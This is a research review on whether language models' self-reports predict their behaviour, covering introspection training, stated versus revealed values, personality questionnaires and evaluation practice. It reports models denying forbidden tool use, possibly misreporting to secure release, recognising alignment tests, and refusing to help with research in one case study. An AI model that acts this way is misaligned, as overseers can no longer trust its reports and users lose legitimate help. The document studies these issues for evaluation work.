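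"Risk-seeking" is a broad label that a model might get right by luck, so Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed on five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

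Σ w(i) · o(i),

where w(i) is the weight of attribute i and o(i) is the option's value on it, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. A flat with values of .9 and .3 scores 63 on these two attributes, and one with values of .2 and .8 scores −8, so Macbeth prefers the smaller flat with high ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The examples never mentioned the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as the character and to report the weights they were using. The models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation.

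| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The random weights behind the training examples | .84 | .87 |
| Reports from the original model, without fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

Common sense can't explain the result, because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The original models, which could only guess from general knowledge, had correlations close to zero. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. Someone who knew the random weights exactly would have scored .84 for GPT-4o, because the model had learned them imperfectly and the researchers had to estimate its weights from a limited number of choices.

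For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The models therefore couldn't have memorised the tested weights from the examples of correct reports. Plunkett and colleagues also say this training improved, at least to some degree, the models' reports about choices whose weights the researchers had not instilled.

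A model's reports about its choices may still come from stored facts. While learning from 50 of Macbeth's choices, a model may have formed an association such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which it can repeat without using whatever drives its choices. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. The same explanation fits Betley's risk-seeking models, since training on risky choices may also have taught them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Researchers could test this explanation by changing a model's choices without giving it new examples to learn from, for instance by editing its activations, and checking whether its reports change too.

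The experiment also lacks an outside predictor. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 choices, and both ended up close to the same random weights, so each model's reports would probably fit the other's choices nearly as well as its own. The reports show that a model can describe what it learned from examples, but that knowledge needn't be specific to the model.

### Reinforcement learning on many kinds of question

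These studies trained models to imitate correct answers. Zeng and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, and trained on many kinds of question about the model's behaviour. Most of the questions were about edits to a prompt, as in their benchmark. Models without this training had shown little skill on that benchmark.

The researchers first needed many prompt edits with known effects. An auxiliary language model split prompts from roughly 100 public datasets into parts and proposed edits meant to either change the target model's answer or leave it the same. The target model then answered the original and edited prompts several times. If an edit didn't have the intended effect, the auxiliary model received this feedback and tried again. The pipeline ran separately for each target model, because an edit that changes Llama's answer may not change Qwen's. For Llama-3.1-8B, it produced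 1,088 to 1,275 examples per question type. The researchers balanced the Yes/No examples so that always giving the same answer would be right at most 57.5 per cent of the time.

During training, a reply earned 0.5 for the right format and up to 1 more for accuracy, so a correct Yes/No reply earned 1.5 and a wrong but readable one earned 0.5. Probabilities were scored for accuracy as in the benchmark, by one minus the squared error. Averaged over many examples, this score is highest when the model states the true rate, even if each measured outcome is only 0 or 1. If the true rate is .3, a model that always states .3 scores .79 on average, and one that always states 0 scores .70. The Yes/No reward is highest when the model always gives the more likely reply, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, so only the probability questions reward a model for stating its distribution accurately.

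Training on a mixture of question types improved overall skill for Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training on a single type often helped with other types too, but unevenly. Imitation training on the same data transferred much worse. It severely reduced Llama's skill on question types outside the training set, and reinforcement learning afterwards didn't restore it.

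A second source of training data was simulated conversations in which an auxiliary model tested the target model for behaviours such as self-preservation. The auxiliary model changed something partway through, and the target model had to predict, without seeing the full conversation, how a judge would score its later behaviour from 1 to 10. Training on these predictions alone improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's scores on the single-prompt benchmark but lowered Qwen3-8B's.

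Zeng and colleagues then made the same comparison as Binder. They trained Llama and Qwen to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer, and had each model predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. For Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, they found an advantage for models predicting themselves. But the predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. Much of what the models learned was probably how language models in general react to edits.

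This differs from Binder's main result, where Llama predicted its own answers better than the stronger GPT-4o did. The type of question may explain the difference. The second letter of the next word depends on small preferences that differ between models, while whether a misleading hint changes an answer depends more on how hard the problem is and how persuasive the hint is, which any capable model can judge. Binder's "Are you sure?" test was of this second kind, and there too the other model did as well as the model predicting itself.

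### The moving target

A model's predictions and its behaviour come from the same weights, so training one can change the other. Suppose a model gives in to pressure in 40 per cent of cases, and its developers train it to answer "40" when asked how often it does so. If the training also lowers the actual rate to 30 per cent, the answer the model learned will be 10 percentage points too high.

The developers could measure the new model, train the original again on the new figure, and repeat:

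M(k+1) = train(M(0), record of M(k)).

The process succeeds when the new model's behavior matches the record used to train it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The process is not guaranteed to reach one, and each round requires new measurements.

Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways. Binder and colleagues noticed that M1's behaviour shifted slightly during training, so they trained M2 on the shifted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues computed most of their training labels once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. When they recomputed the labels periodically as a check, the results didn't differ significantly. For their final scores, they compared each trained model's predictions with its own new behaviour, so an outdated prediction would count as wrong.

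Blandfort and Pawar measured the shift directly in four models. They studied the inclination to say yes, which differs a lot between models. A model might choose the answer that expresses a desire for power in 70 per cent of cases when that answer is "Yes", but in only 40 per cent when it is "No". Its gap is then 30 points. The researchers trained each model for one round on its own record, with prompts that showed example questions and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "Yes". They then compared its predicted gaps with its measured ones in 40 categories it hadn't trained on.

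| Model | Correlation with own gaps, before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

All four models learned to predict themselves much better, and Llama's behaviour shifted considerably. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. But according to their column labels, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better, while Qwen's fit its old behaviour better. If the labels are the wrong way round, Llama is the model whose predictions fit its old behaviour better. Either way, only one of the four models clearly describes its former self. The researchers also say that models predicted better the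 less they shifted, but DeepSeek shifted least and predicted worst. The experiment therefore gives only limited evidence of how much the shift harms predictions.

Gemma and Qwen reached .76 without any training, far above the .04 average for direct self-reports across the nine evaluations described earlier. Models may therefore be better at predicting their tendency to say yes than their behavior under pressure. The table doesn't include an outsider's predictions, so it can't show whether an outsider could predict the models equally well.

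### What carries over to other behaviour

After Gemma was trained to predict its yes-saying, it also became better at predicting its behaviour on DiscrimEval, which tests whether demographics affect a decision. The correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose from zero to .41. But training had also made Gemma behave more like other models, so the cross-model mean became a better predictor of Gemma too, by .12. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this improvement and count the remaining .29 as specific to Gemma.

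The remainder was also positive for the other three models (.07 to .14), but this is weak support. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only .04, and most of its remainder came from a decline in the cross-model mean. For Llama and Qwen, the DiscrimEval measurements were too noisy to pass the study's reliability filter. Even Gemma's improvement was narrow, since its self-reports about sycophancy became less accurate.

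The researchers also trained models only on how they differ from others, asking, for example, how many more or fewer times than a typical model they would answer Yes. This raised Gemma's remainder on DiscrimEval to .40, but DeepSeek's fell slightly below zero.

A third experiment repeated Binder's kind of training on 30,000 questions about single answers and tested whether it also improved predictions of rates.

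| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Direct self-reports of rates (correlation), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | .18 → .19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | .03 → −.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | .02 → .04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored between 38 and 43 per cent on the single answers. All four models learned to predict these much better, but their predictions of rates hardly changed. This confirms that Binder's training works on newer models. Because the experiment has no M2, it doesn't show whether these models can predict themselves better than other models can.

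Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training improves predictions only at the level at which the model is trained. This fits their hypothesis from the previous section that no single computation contains a rate, so the model would have to memorise one for each family of questions. They suggest testing this by training a simple classifier to read a model's own rates from its activations. If the classifier succeeded, the activations would contain the information, and the difficulty would be putting it into words.

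The training method may also help explain the narrow gains. Blandfort and Pawar used imitation training, which in Zeng's experiments transferred poorly between types of question, while reinforcement learning transferred better. These studies don't show whether reinforcement learning on rates would carry over to new behaviours.

### Making the behaviour fit the description

If a model says it gives in to pressure in 10 per cent of cases and the measured rate is 40 per cent, training can correct either the statement or the behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train directly for agreement between a model's answers, including between its behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a contradiction between two answers that look reasonable on their own.

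Their proposal adds a term to the usual training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is its score on ordinary training, and φ is a score for how well the answers y₁ to yₙ to the prompts x₁ to xₙ fit together. The number λ sets how much consistency counts. For a self-prediction, φ could be minus the squared difference between the stated and the measured rate. With rates of .10 and .40, it would be −.09.

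That score improves equally whether the stated figure rises or the actual rate falls. Pres and colleagues call training that changes the statement self-description, and training that changes the behaviour self-alignment. They expect the two to help each other, because a model that can identify its own failures provides a signal for correcting them, and a well-behaved model is easier to describe. They have not yet demonstrated this in general.

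Consistency alone wouldn't make a model good. A model that always gives in to pressure, and says that it does, would get a perfect consistency score, so the objective keeps the ordinary training term. Pres and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the experiment.

Training the model's behaviour to match its description would partly avoid the problem of a moving target, because the description could stay fixed. Arabi and colleagues did something similar with their simulated coins, where the prompt gave the target percentage. For a behaviour such as giving in to pressure, developers would still have to measure the rate to know whether training had worked, and they could measure it only in situations they had thought to test.

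## When can evaluators rely on what a model says about itself?

Evaluators usually ask a model about its values or personality and hope that the answers indicate how it will behave. Few of these models have been trained to predict themselves. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared such answers with behaviour and reported correlations from nearly 1 to below zero. Self-reports predicted behaviour best when the question closely resembled the later task, and poorly when they described a broad trait and were compared with behaviour in many situations.

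### General principles and concrete choices

A model may endorse a principle in general but depart from it in a particular case. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) pairs each of 23 questions about general principles with several concrete cases, always with two options. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one matching case, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits another person. In a second version, swerving would hit two other people.

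The researchers asked each general question in ten paraphrases and calculated

D = |share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of paraphrases in which the model endorses it|.

D averaged .37 for GPT-4.1 and .36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from .06 on one question to 1 on another, where the model always endorsed one principle and always acted on the other.

Some of these deviations are not contradictions. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. The matching case casts the model as Peter, who has to choose between Veronica and Flora. The general question calls for a prediction about people and the case calls for a choice in character, so a model could answer both correctly and still score a large deviation. Another case begins "The nurse walked into the room" and lets the model continue only with "she"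 or "he", so a model that opposes gender stereotypes can't give a neutral answer.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested what happens when models may decline to choose. It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, the model compared the values in pairs. For the revealed ranking, it decided 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict, with each decision counting as a win for some values and a loss for others. In some versions the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the researchers left these answers out of the rankings.

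| Where the model could answer neutrally | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varies widely; about .2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Only when stating its values | Much higher overall; about .7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

A model that has to choose between two values it ranks about equally will pick one for a trivial reason, such as the wording. Allowing a neutral answer removes these arbitrary choices from the stated ranking, so the remaining choices reflect stronger preferences. But allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas removes most of the data. Some small Mistral models answered nearly all the dilemmas neutrally, which left too few decisions to rank 16 values.

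The right set-up depends on what the model will be doing. An agent that must either send an email or not can't reply "Depends", so the forced choices are the better guide to its behaviour. A chat assistant can reply "Depends", so for an assistant the high rate of neutral answers is itself a finding, and it means that the model has no fixed order of values to report.

Whether more capable models appear more consistent also depends on the set-up. They had more consistent rankings when only the stated part allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of .58 across 16 models), but the other two set-ups showed no such relationship. Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it decided the dilemmas. This made the stated and revealed rankings agree more for a few models, but less for many.

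### Personality traits and observed behaviour

Personality questionnaires have been a less reliable guide to models' behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on human questionnaires and tasks from psychology. Post-training had made the models' self-descriptions more stable and consistent, but they rarely predicted behaviour. When they did, the relationship was often the opposite of the one found in people. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its self-description much more than its behaviour.

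Human traits may simply be the wrong terms for describing language models, and Contreras designed his 300 questionnaire items to rule out that explanation. The items describe behaviors that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and a statistical analysis grouped 100 of them into five traits. He then gave each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests, five times each. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample.

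| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

With 25 models, each correlation between self-ratings and human ratings has a standard error of about .2, so the individual correlations are imprecise. But the interval for their average is −.07 to .18, while noise in the human ratings would have allowed correlations between .55 and .78. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people agreed most about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

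Verbosity is a partial exception. Its interval includes zero, and models that described themselves as wordy did not write noticeably more words (r = .12). Their self-descriptions may instead reflect how often they add things nobody asked for.

Evaluators who check a model's self-reports against AI judges could miss how poorly those reports match people's judgments. On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed fairly well with the AI judges (.53) and hardly at all with people who read the same kind of replies (.18). The agreement with the AI judges remained after allowing for the replies' length and formatting. The difference between the two figures is only just significant, in one uncorrected test, so it is a reason for caution more than an established effect.

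Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched models' statements about themselves more closely to the behaviour being tested. They turned items from human questionnaires into statements about giving advice. In one, the model says it recommends seeing things from the other person's side when you are upset with them. For each statement, they generated everyday dilemmas in which one option follows the recommendation and the other contradicts it. Ten people from a pool of 550 chose the option they thought better in each of 2,357 dilemmas, and 25 models each gave advice on every dilemma 20 times.

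All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This is weaker evidence against the self-ratings than it seems, because the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, to avoid cases with an obviously right answer. People therefore also chose the impulsive option between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, and many of them would presumably call themselves careful. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait than others, and that result avoids this problem.

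### Where self-reports did predict behaviour

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20. Psychologists get closer to .47 with the Theory of Planned Behavior, by asking people what they intend to do in one specific situation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to four tasks and 11 models. Each model answered the questionnaire and did the task under 54 combinations of settings, including temperature, random seed and system prompt. The correlation across these runs measures whether a model acted more in line with a statement in runs where it endorsed the statement more strongly.

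| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy under group pressure | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotypes in a sorting task | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The correlation averages .40 across the first three tasks in a shared conversation, which is within the human range. Questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits reached .07 at most on the same tasks. Including the sorting task lowers the average to .25, because models that stated a stronger intention to sort without bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation on that task, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. An evaluator who believed the models' statements would still have ranked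 the runs in the wrong order.

Separating the conversations removed the link between stated and actual sycophancy. The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly stable between the two set-ups (.59), but their behaviour was not. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire had worked as a weak instruction, so a model that had just rated a policy tended to follow it. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations after the separation. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

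Part of this collapse may come from the design. A random seed only fixes which tokens the software draws, so what a model says in one conversation could not predict the seed's effect in another. A model might report its average level of sycophancy accurately and still score zero on this test. Giving the models distinct characters to play should have created real differences to report, and it did make their self-reports more stable, but their behaviour still didn't match those reports. The correlation for sycophancy rose only to .09, and the one for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

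Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences predicted their behavior much more strongly, even though every query was a new conversation. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed five unnamed frontier models every possible pair from a list of 72 entities that could receive donations and asked which entity they preferred in each pair. The researchers then checked whether what the models did for users followed the same order of preference.

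| Later behaviour | Relationship with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two to donate to | .94 to .98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to give the donation advice | .57 to .83, with more refusals for less preferred entities |
| Answering reading questions that earn a donation | Positive in two models, negative in one, absent in two |
| Carrying out assistant and hacking tasks that earn a donation | No detectable effect |

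Even where preferences affected the reading questions, the effect was tiny. One model answered 88.9 per cent correctly for the entities it liked least and 89.5 per cent for those it liked best. The last row is weak evidence of no effect, because the researchers could test only ten entities per model. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may outweigh any preference once a model is working on a task for a user, or that the preferences are shallow associations too weak to affect its work.

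Other studies found the same limit. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices across seven models, but the preferences did not act as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their moves in three social dilemma games. Models without an assigned persona seemed more concerned about others and the environment in their answers than in the games, where they favoured their own payoff.

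### What the successful cases have in common

In several of these studies, self-reports predicted behaviour better when the questions were specific. Questions about one intended action predicted behaviour where Big Five traits did not, and in Blandfort and Pawar's study, self-predictions improved when the model saw the exact test questions. But specific vocabulary is not enough. Contreras's items describe things that language models do, but they are about what a model "tends" to do in general, and they did not predict behaviour.

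"Which of these two charities do you prefer?" and "Which of these two should I donate to?" are almost the same question, so the correlation of .94 or more means the models answered it consistently. Questions closer to the task get answers that better predict what the model will do, but asking them saves the evaluator less effort compared with running the task itself.

Putting the self-report and the behavioral test in the same conversation also raises the correlation, but this does not help an evaluator predict deployment, where users will not give the model a questionnaire first. Gu and colleagues warn of the same effect when researchers ask about a principle and a concrete case in one chat, because the model's later answer tends to stay consistent with its earlier one. A self-report meant to predict deployment therefore belongs in its own conversation.

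A model's score on a trait depends on the format of the questions, even when they cover the same behaviours. In addition to direct statements, Contreras wrote short scenarios about these behaviours, each with four possible responses. Models that scored high on the statements were no more likely to score high on the scenarios (r = −.07 on average). If two formats rank the models in unrelated ways, at least one of them measures the trait poorly.

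The studies also correlate different things. Slama's team ranked entities for one model at a time, Kocielnik's team ranked runs of one model under different settings, and Contreras ranked 25 models against each other. A model could reliably recommend the charities it says it prefers and still falsely claim to be unusually cautious. A developer choosing between two models needs the kind of evidence Contreras looked for, and the results are weakest there.

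### Ignorance, denial and misreporting

When a model says it would never break a rule and then breaks it, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have no information about how often it breaks the rule. Post-training may have taught it to deny breaking rules, regardless of what it could infer about its own behavior. Or it may give a false answer to achieve something, such as its own release.

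The paired comparisons in Blandfort and Pawar's study help a little to separate these. On PropensityBench, the models had flatly denied using forbidden tools. When they were asked instead in which of two situations they would be more likely to use them, their answers had a correlation of .21 with their behaviour, close to the .26 for the generic-agent question. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither version requires the model to state an incriminating number about itself.

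The models therefore had some relevant information that they did not use when they answered directly, which counts against pure ignorance. But asking about AI agents in general recovered as much of that information as the comparison did. The unused information seems to have been general knowledge of when AI systems misbehave, rather than a private record of the model's own conduct. That fits a trained habit of denial better than the concealment of a known fact.

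Models understated their harmful behaviour, as a model concealing it would. But they also understated how many exam questions they would answer correctly, by 8 points on average, which made them look less capable. Some of the understatement probably comes from a tendency to give low numbers, so the direction of the errors doesn't show whether a model is concealing its behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar also varied the incentives and the tone of their questions. Changing the tone did not generally produce better answers, and the tests did not establish how much of the error was deliberate. A stronger test would use a model that researchers have trained to have a particular tendency, as they did with the 100 characters' weights, so that the correct answer is known. They could tell the model in some conversations that an admission will lead to retraining and in others that it will have no consequences.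 A model that conceals what it knows should be more accurate when told there will be no consequences, while an ignorant model would be equally inaccurate in both conditions.

The remedy for an inaccurate self-report depends on its cause. If the model lacks information, providing more helps. If it habitually denies things, a different question format may get around the habit. If it misreports deliberately, no format is safe, because the model could adapt its answers to any of them. Slama and colleagues note that a model can pursue a hidden goal only if its preferences influence its behaviour. They found that preferences influenced the advice models gave but hardly affected their task performance, and they did not test for concealment.

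If a model recognises a test, its behaviour there may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a model recognises the test cases and breaks a rule in none of them, but breaks it in 20 per cent of similar cases in real use. Researchers who compare its predictions with the test results will count a prediction of 0 per cent as perfect and one of 20 per cent as a 20-point error, although the second is more useful. Agreement between what a model says and what it does in tests is therefore evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A 2025 post by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Slama's team cites, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation.

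### Why a constant correction fails

If models understate their rates by 19 points on average, an evaluator might add 19 points to every self-report. The table applies this correction to the average biases that Blandfort and Pawar measured.

| Evaluation | Signed bias | After adding .19 |
|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | −.42 | −.23 |
| τ² transfer | −.38 | −.19 |
| MASK | −.34 | −.15 |
| Agentic misalignment | −.33 | −.14 |
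| τ² policy | −.12 | +.07 |
| Sycophancy | −.08 | +.11 |
| Capability | −.08 | +.11 |
| Reward hacking | −.02 | +.17 |

The correction removes less than half of the understatement on PropensityBench. It turns a nearly correct average on reward hacking into an overstatement of 17 points. It also overstates harmful behaviour in models that behave well. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the agentic misalignment scenarios, but the correction would raise an accurate prediction of 0 per cent to 19 per cent.

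Even the right constant for a particular evaluation would remove only part of the error, because

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

Suppose a model breaks a rule 10, 40 and 70 per cent of the time in three situations, and predicts 0 per cent for each. Its bias is −40 points. Adding 40 points makes every prediction 40 per cent, which is correct on average but still 30 points off in two of the three situations. The evaluator also still can't tell which situation is dangerous, because adding a constant to every prediction never changes how the predictions correlate with the actual rates.

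The bias also depends on the wording, since explaining what reward hacking meant drastically changed some models' predictions. An evaluator would need to estimate the correction for the same model, behaviour and question, which requires measuring the behaviour and so makes the self-report unnecessary.

### Forecasting behaviour that nobody has tested

Some behaviour is too expensive or too dangerous to test, such as what an agent does over several weeks with access to a company's accounts. Self-reports look most attractive in these cases, and the alternatives are also weak. The table gives the average correlations with measured rates in Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations.

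| What the evaluator has | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Direct self-report | .04 |
| | Asking about it as a conflict between the model's values | .09 |
| | Generic-agent question | .16 |
| | Choosing the likelier of two situations | .22 |
| The model's record in other situations | Forecast by another model | .28 |
| Other models' records in the same situation | Cross-model mean | .53 |

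(The comparison of two situations leaves out DiscrimEval. Without that evaluation, the direct self-reports would still average only about .06.)

An evaluator who has only a description should ask the model to compare situations instead of asking for a rate. The answers help the evaluator decide which situations to investigate first, but they don't indicate how often the behaviour will occur. To estimate how often, Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-agent question, together with the exact scenarios if the evaluator has written them but can't run them. They call it the best-calibrated form of question they found, which is true of its average bias but not of its typical error.

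They also recommend looking at a similar model that somebody has already tested. That works when the obstacle is cost or access, but not when nobody can safely test the behaviour in any model. The .53 also comes from averaging several models, and their study did not test using just one closely related model, such as the previous version from the same developer. On τ² policy, where each model broke the airline's rules in different situations, the mean of the other models did not help.

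Blandfort and Pawar trained a forecast on both a model's self-reports and other models' records. On each evaluation, it did about as well as the better of the two sources alone, so combining them added little.

The model's own behaviour in a related situation can be a better starting point. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimated preferences and decision errors from a model's moves in one game and used them to predict its moves in another. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as ones that assumed the model would carry out its instructions almost perfectly. The difficulty is knowing which situations are related. Blandfort and Pawar's invented scenarios predicted the real ones well for agentic misalignment but poorly elsewhere.

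### Screening for harmful tendencies

When evaluators screen models for a harmful tendency by asking about it, the value of an answer depends on how often models with and without the tendency would give it. Suppose 20 of 100 models have the tendency, and 18 of them deny it while two admit it. Of the other 80, 78 deny it and two wrongly admit it. The chance that a model has the tendency is 20 per cent before anyone asks, about 19 per cent after a denial and 50 per cent after an admission. These numbers are invented, but models did deny rule-breaking in every condition of PropensityBench, and a denial carries no information if every model gives it.

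It is therefore worth following up when a model admits to a tendency, but evaluators should not test less because it denies one. An admission was informative when models that Betley's team had trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. However, those models had learned the tendency from narrow training and had not been taught to deny it.

Questionnaires about harmful attitudes have the same weakness as those about personality. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the wording changed, but Kocielnik and colleagues describe the relationship between the scores and actual behaviour as weak to negative. If the relationship is negative, evaluators who use such a test for screening would flag the wrong models.

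Measuring behaviour directly also produces errors, but evaluators can inspect them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an AI judge flagged a small share of interactions as sabotage of research. People read the flagged interactions and found that all were false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable basis for a less than ideal choice. The evaluators also found, without looking for it, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Asking the models whether they would sabotage research would have covered only sabotage and left no transcript of the behaviour to check.

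In screening, the generic-agent question can suggest which situations make AI systems in general more likely to misbehave. On PropensityBench, it did so where direct questions failed. It can't show whether a particular model is safer than others, since the answer is about all of them.

### Describing a model's values

Sometimes the self-report is what an evaluator wants to measure. If users ask a model for its opinion on euthanasia or which charity they should give to, its answers are the behaviour being evaluated, and their consistency matters even if they don't predict what else it does. Contreras similarly offers his questionnaire as a way to study how post-training shapes a model's self-description, not as a predictor of what the model will do.

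Measuring a model's answers directly means asking each question repeatedly, in separate conversations and with different wordings. Evaluators should let the model answer "it depends" and should report how often it does. The models Mahajan tested gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the questions about their values. A ranking that leaves out these answers covers only the comparisons in which the model took a side.

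Evaluators can infer the values that guide a model's decisions from its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues have a model state how likely the possible outcomes are and make a decision. They then calculate which weights on the possible mistakes would best explain its decisions. Suppose a model recommends antibiotics when it puts the chance of an infection at 30 per cent, but not at 20 per cent. It is then treating a missed infection as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. If the model says it considers the two mistakes equally bad, its statement doesn't match its decisions. The method relies on the model's stated probabilities, which are also self-reports, so errors in them would distort the estimated weights.

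Comparing a model's answers with other models' answers is a useful check before attributing a value to that model in particular. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferences of this kind were generally similar across the models tested. Slama's team did not examine whether one model's stated preferences predict another model's donation advice. If they predict it almost as well as the other model's own stated preferences do, the ranking describes what current AI assistants tend to favour, and evaluators could learn about a particular model only from how it differs from the others.
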